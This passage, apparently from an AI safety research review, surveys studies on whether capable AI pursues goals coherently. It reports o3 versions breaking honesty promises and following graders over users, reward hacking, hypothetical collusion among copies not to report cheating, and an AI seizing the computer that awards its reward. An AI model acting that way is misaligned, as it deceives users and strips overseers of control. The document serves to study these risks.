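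Soares replied that if you asked such a system for the most face-like thing possible, the result would not look very human.

One reader objected that this depends on what you ask for. A face generator can produce its most typical face, and the reader posted an example that looked ordinary. Others thought Soares must instead mean searching for the image that a face-detection program scores highest, which often produces strange patterns. They argued that this search is the relevant comparison, because an AI that optimises for something also looks for whatever scores highest. If you want a brilliant essay, you don't want the most probable one, which for a language model may be the same word repeated.

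The two sides describe different amounts of optimisation. A generator that produces a typical face does almost no searching, so small errors in what it has learned stay small. A search through billions of images for the highest score will find any such errors. Grace's evidence is therefore reassuring about AI that acts as a good person typically would, but offers little reassurance about AI that searches every possible future for the one it rates highest.

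It's doubtful that a capable AI would do the second. Another reader pointed out that people don't behave like this. Someone looking for a partner doesn't search for whoever would most strongly trigger their idea of a good relationship, and would probably avoid such a person. The comparison with faces is also too favourable to AI, because people can tell at once whether a picture shows a face and so can correct the training data, but they can't reliably recognise a good future or a safe design for a factory.

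### Random and systematic errors

If more capable AI pursued goals more strongly, its failures should increasingly look like the consistent pursuit of something. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a version of this. They asked AI models the same questions at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is what the wrong answers have in common, and variance is how much the answers differ from one attempt to the next. A model that picks the same wrong answer all 30 times has only bias, while one that picks a different answer each time has mostly variance. The paper's measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

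The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. They answered science and general knowledge questions, repaired software, and responded to questions about AI safety. Across all tasks, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. When Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones were much more incoherent, though about equally accurate, so the pattern isn't only due to hard questions taking longer. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

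Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of questions, but size had mixed effects on the type of error. Errors became more systematic on easy questions and tended to become more random on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small language models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Increasing their size reduced bias (systematic error) faster than variance (random error), so they seemed to learn the right target faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

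Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are evidence against the view that AI systems automatically become more consistent as they become more capable. An AI carrying out a secret plan over months would need to behave consistently over far more steps than the tasks in their study involved.

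But incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has an error of 40, half of it from variance, and a larger model has an error of 10, 80% of it from variance. The larger model is more incoherent, but it is better at hitting its target, because its variance is 8 rather than 20 and its bias is 2 rather than 20.

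Randomness can also be easy to remove. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging 32 left about 3% of it. This works for exam questions and planning, but doesn't help much with actions that an AI can take only once, such as sending a threatening email.

The paper also argues that exact optimisers of a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems, so we shouldn't expect to get one without a lot of effort. That is fair, but companies put in a great deal of effort, and an AI would only need to approximate an optimiser to be dangerous.

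Hägele and colleagues point out the most important limitation themselves. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they don't think training had rewarded the models for anything much different. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, this mistake would come to dominate, because more capable models would follow the reward more exactly.

### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually a program or another AI, determines which attempts earn a reward. A model might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards only what the developers intended, the two kinds of model look identical.

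Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader wanted one thing and OpenAI's leadership another, while the other set implied the reverse. They then tested whose wishes each copy followed. They used training rather than simply stating the grader's wishes in the prompt because a capable model might not believe the prompt, or might recognise a test and choose the answer it thought would look good.

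They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping an explicit promise to be honest. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
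|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Changing its belief about the grader nearly eliminated this dishonesty, so the dishonesty was not a fixed habit.

The pattern also appeared in 14 coding tests where the disagreement was over style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. As training went on, o3 increasingly followed the grader over users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, so the later versions had not simply become easier to influence. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

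*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes cheating from seeking reward, which means trying to please the grader. A well-known boat-racing program learned to spin in circles because this earned points. This was cheating, but the program wasn't seeking reward, because it had no concept of reward. A model that considers cheating, decides that the grader would notice, and does honest work instead is seeking reward without cheating. Such a model is harder to detect because its behaviour is good.

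Højmark and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that training for capability can make a model pursue something its developers didn't intend, and do so more consistently over time. They measure how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, not how much trouble it would go to or how far ahead it plans. They also can't tell whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as keeping developers from changing it. A model may also seek graders' approval in coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation.

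*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This doesn't refute the result for o3, a different model with different training, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models more inclined to please the grader.

### Why varied training might matter

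Such differences may come from how varied the training is. Suppose a company trains a system for 10,000 rounds. If the rounds are split evenly among ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 rounds of reinforcement, but with 1,000 kinds it gets only ten. The habit of working out what the grader rewards could help with every kind of task, so it can be reinforced in all 10,000 rounds in either case. Even if the habit is rare at first, enough variety may let it overtake the tricks.

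*Physics of RL* works this out in a deliberately simple mathematical model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates, and the boundary is nearly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures which pressures in training make a trait more common, and the team has checked it on real models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more variety favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

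A reader of the simpler model noted that arithmetic, like reward-seeking, is useful in almost every environment, though it has nothing to do with pleasing a grader. Trying to do what the user wants would also work in most environments, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over good intentions. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where graders make mistakes, because a model that follows the grader then scores higher than one that does the job properly. If so, improving graders might do more good than making training less varied. Less varied training would probably also make AI less capable.

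An AI can also have motives without having a grand plan. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* counts even the tendency to close every open bracket in code as a motivation. Reward-seeking is broader than that, but it may still be short-sighted. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its own current actions, so different copies generally don't share a goal. Many reward-seekers could also be satisfied with few resources.

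This weakens Karnofsky's argument about many copies, which depends on the copies working together against humanity. If each of 300 million copies pursues a high mark on its own task, none gains from another's success. They might still cooperate if doing so raised all their marks, for instance by agreeing not to report one another's cheating.

Redwood Research thinks reward-seekers of this sort are more likely than AIs that secretly plan for the long term, and easier to defend against. It still expects them to pose an enormous risk if they become wildly superhuman. An AI that wants a high mark could get one by taking over the computer that awards it. If a weak AI tried this, it would usually fail and people would correct it, but a much stronger one might succeed. It would then have a reason to keep people away from the computer for as long as it cared about the mark.
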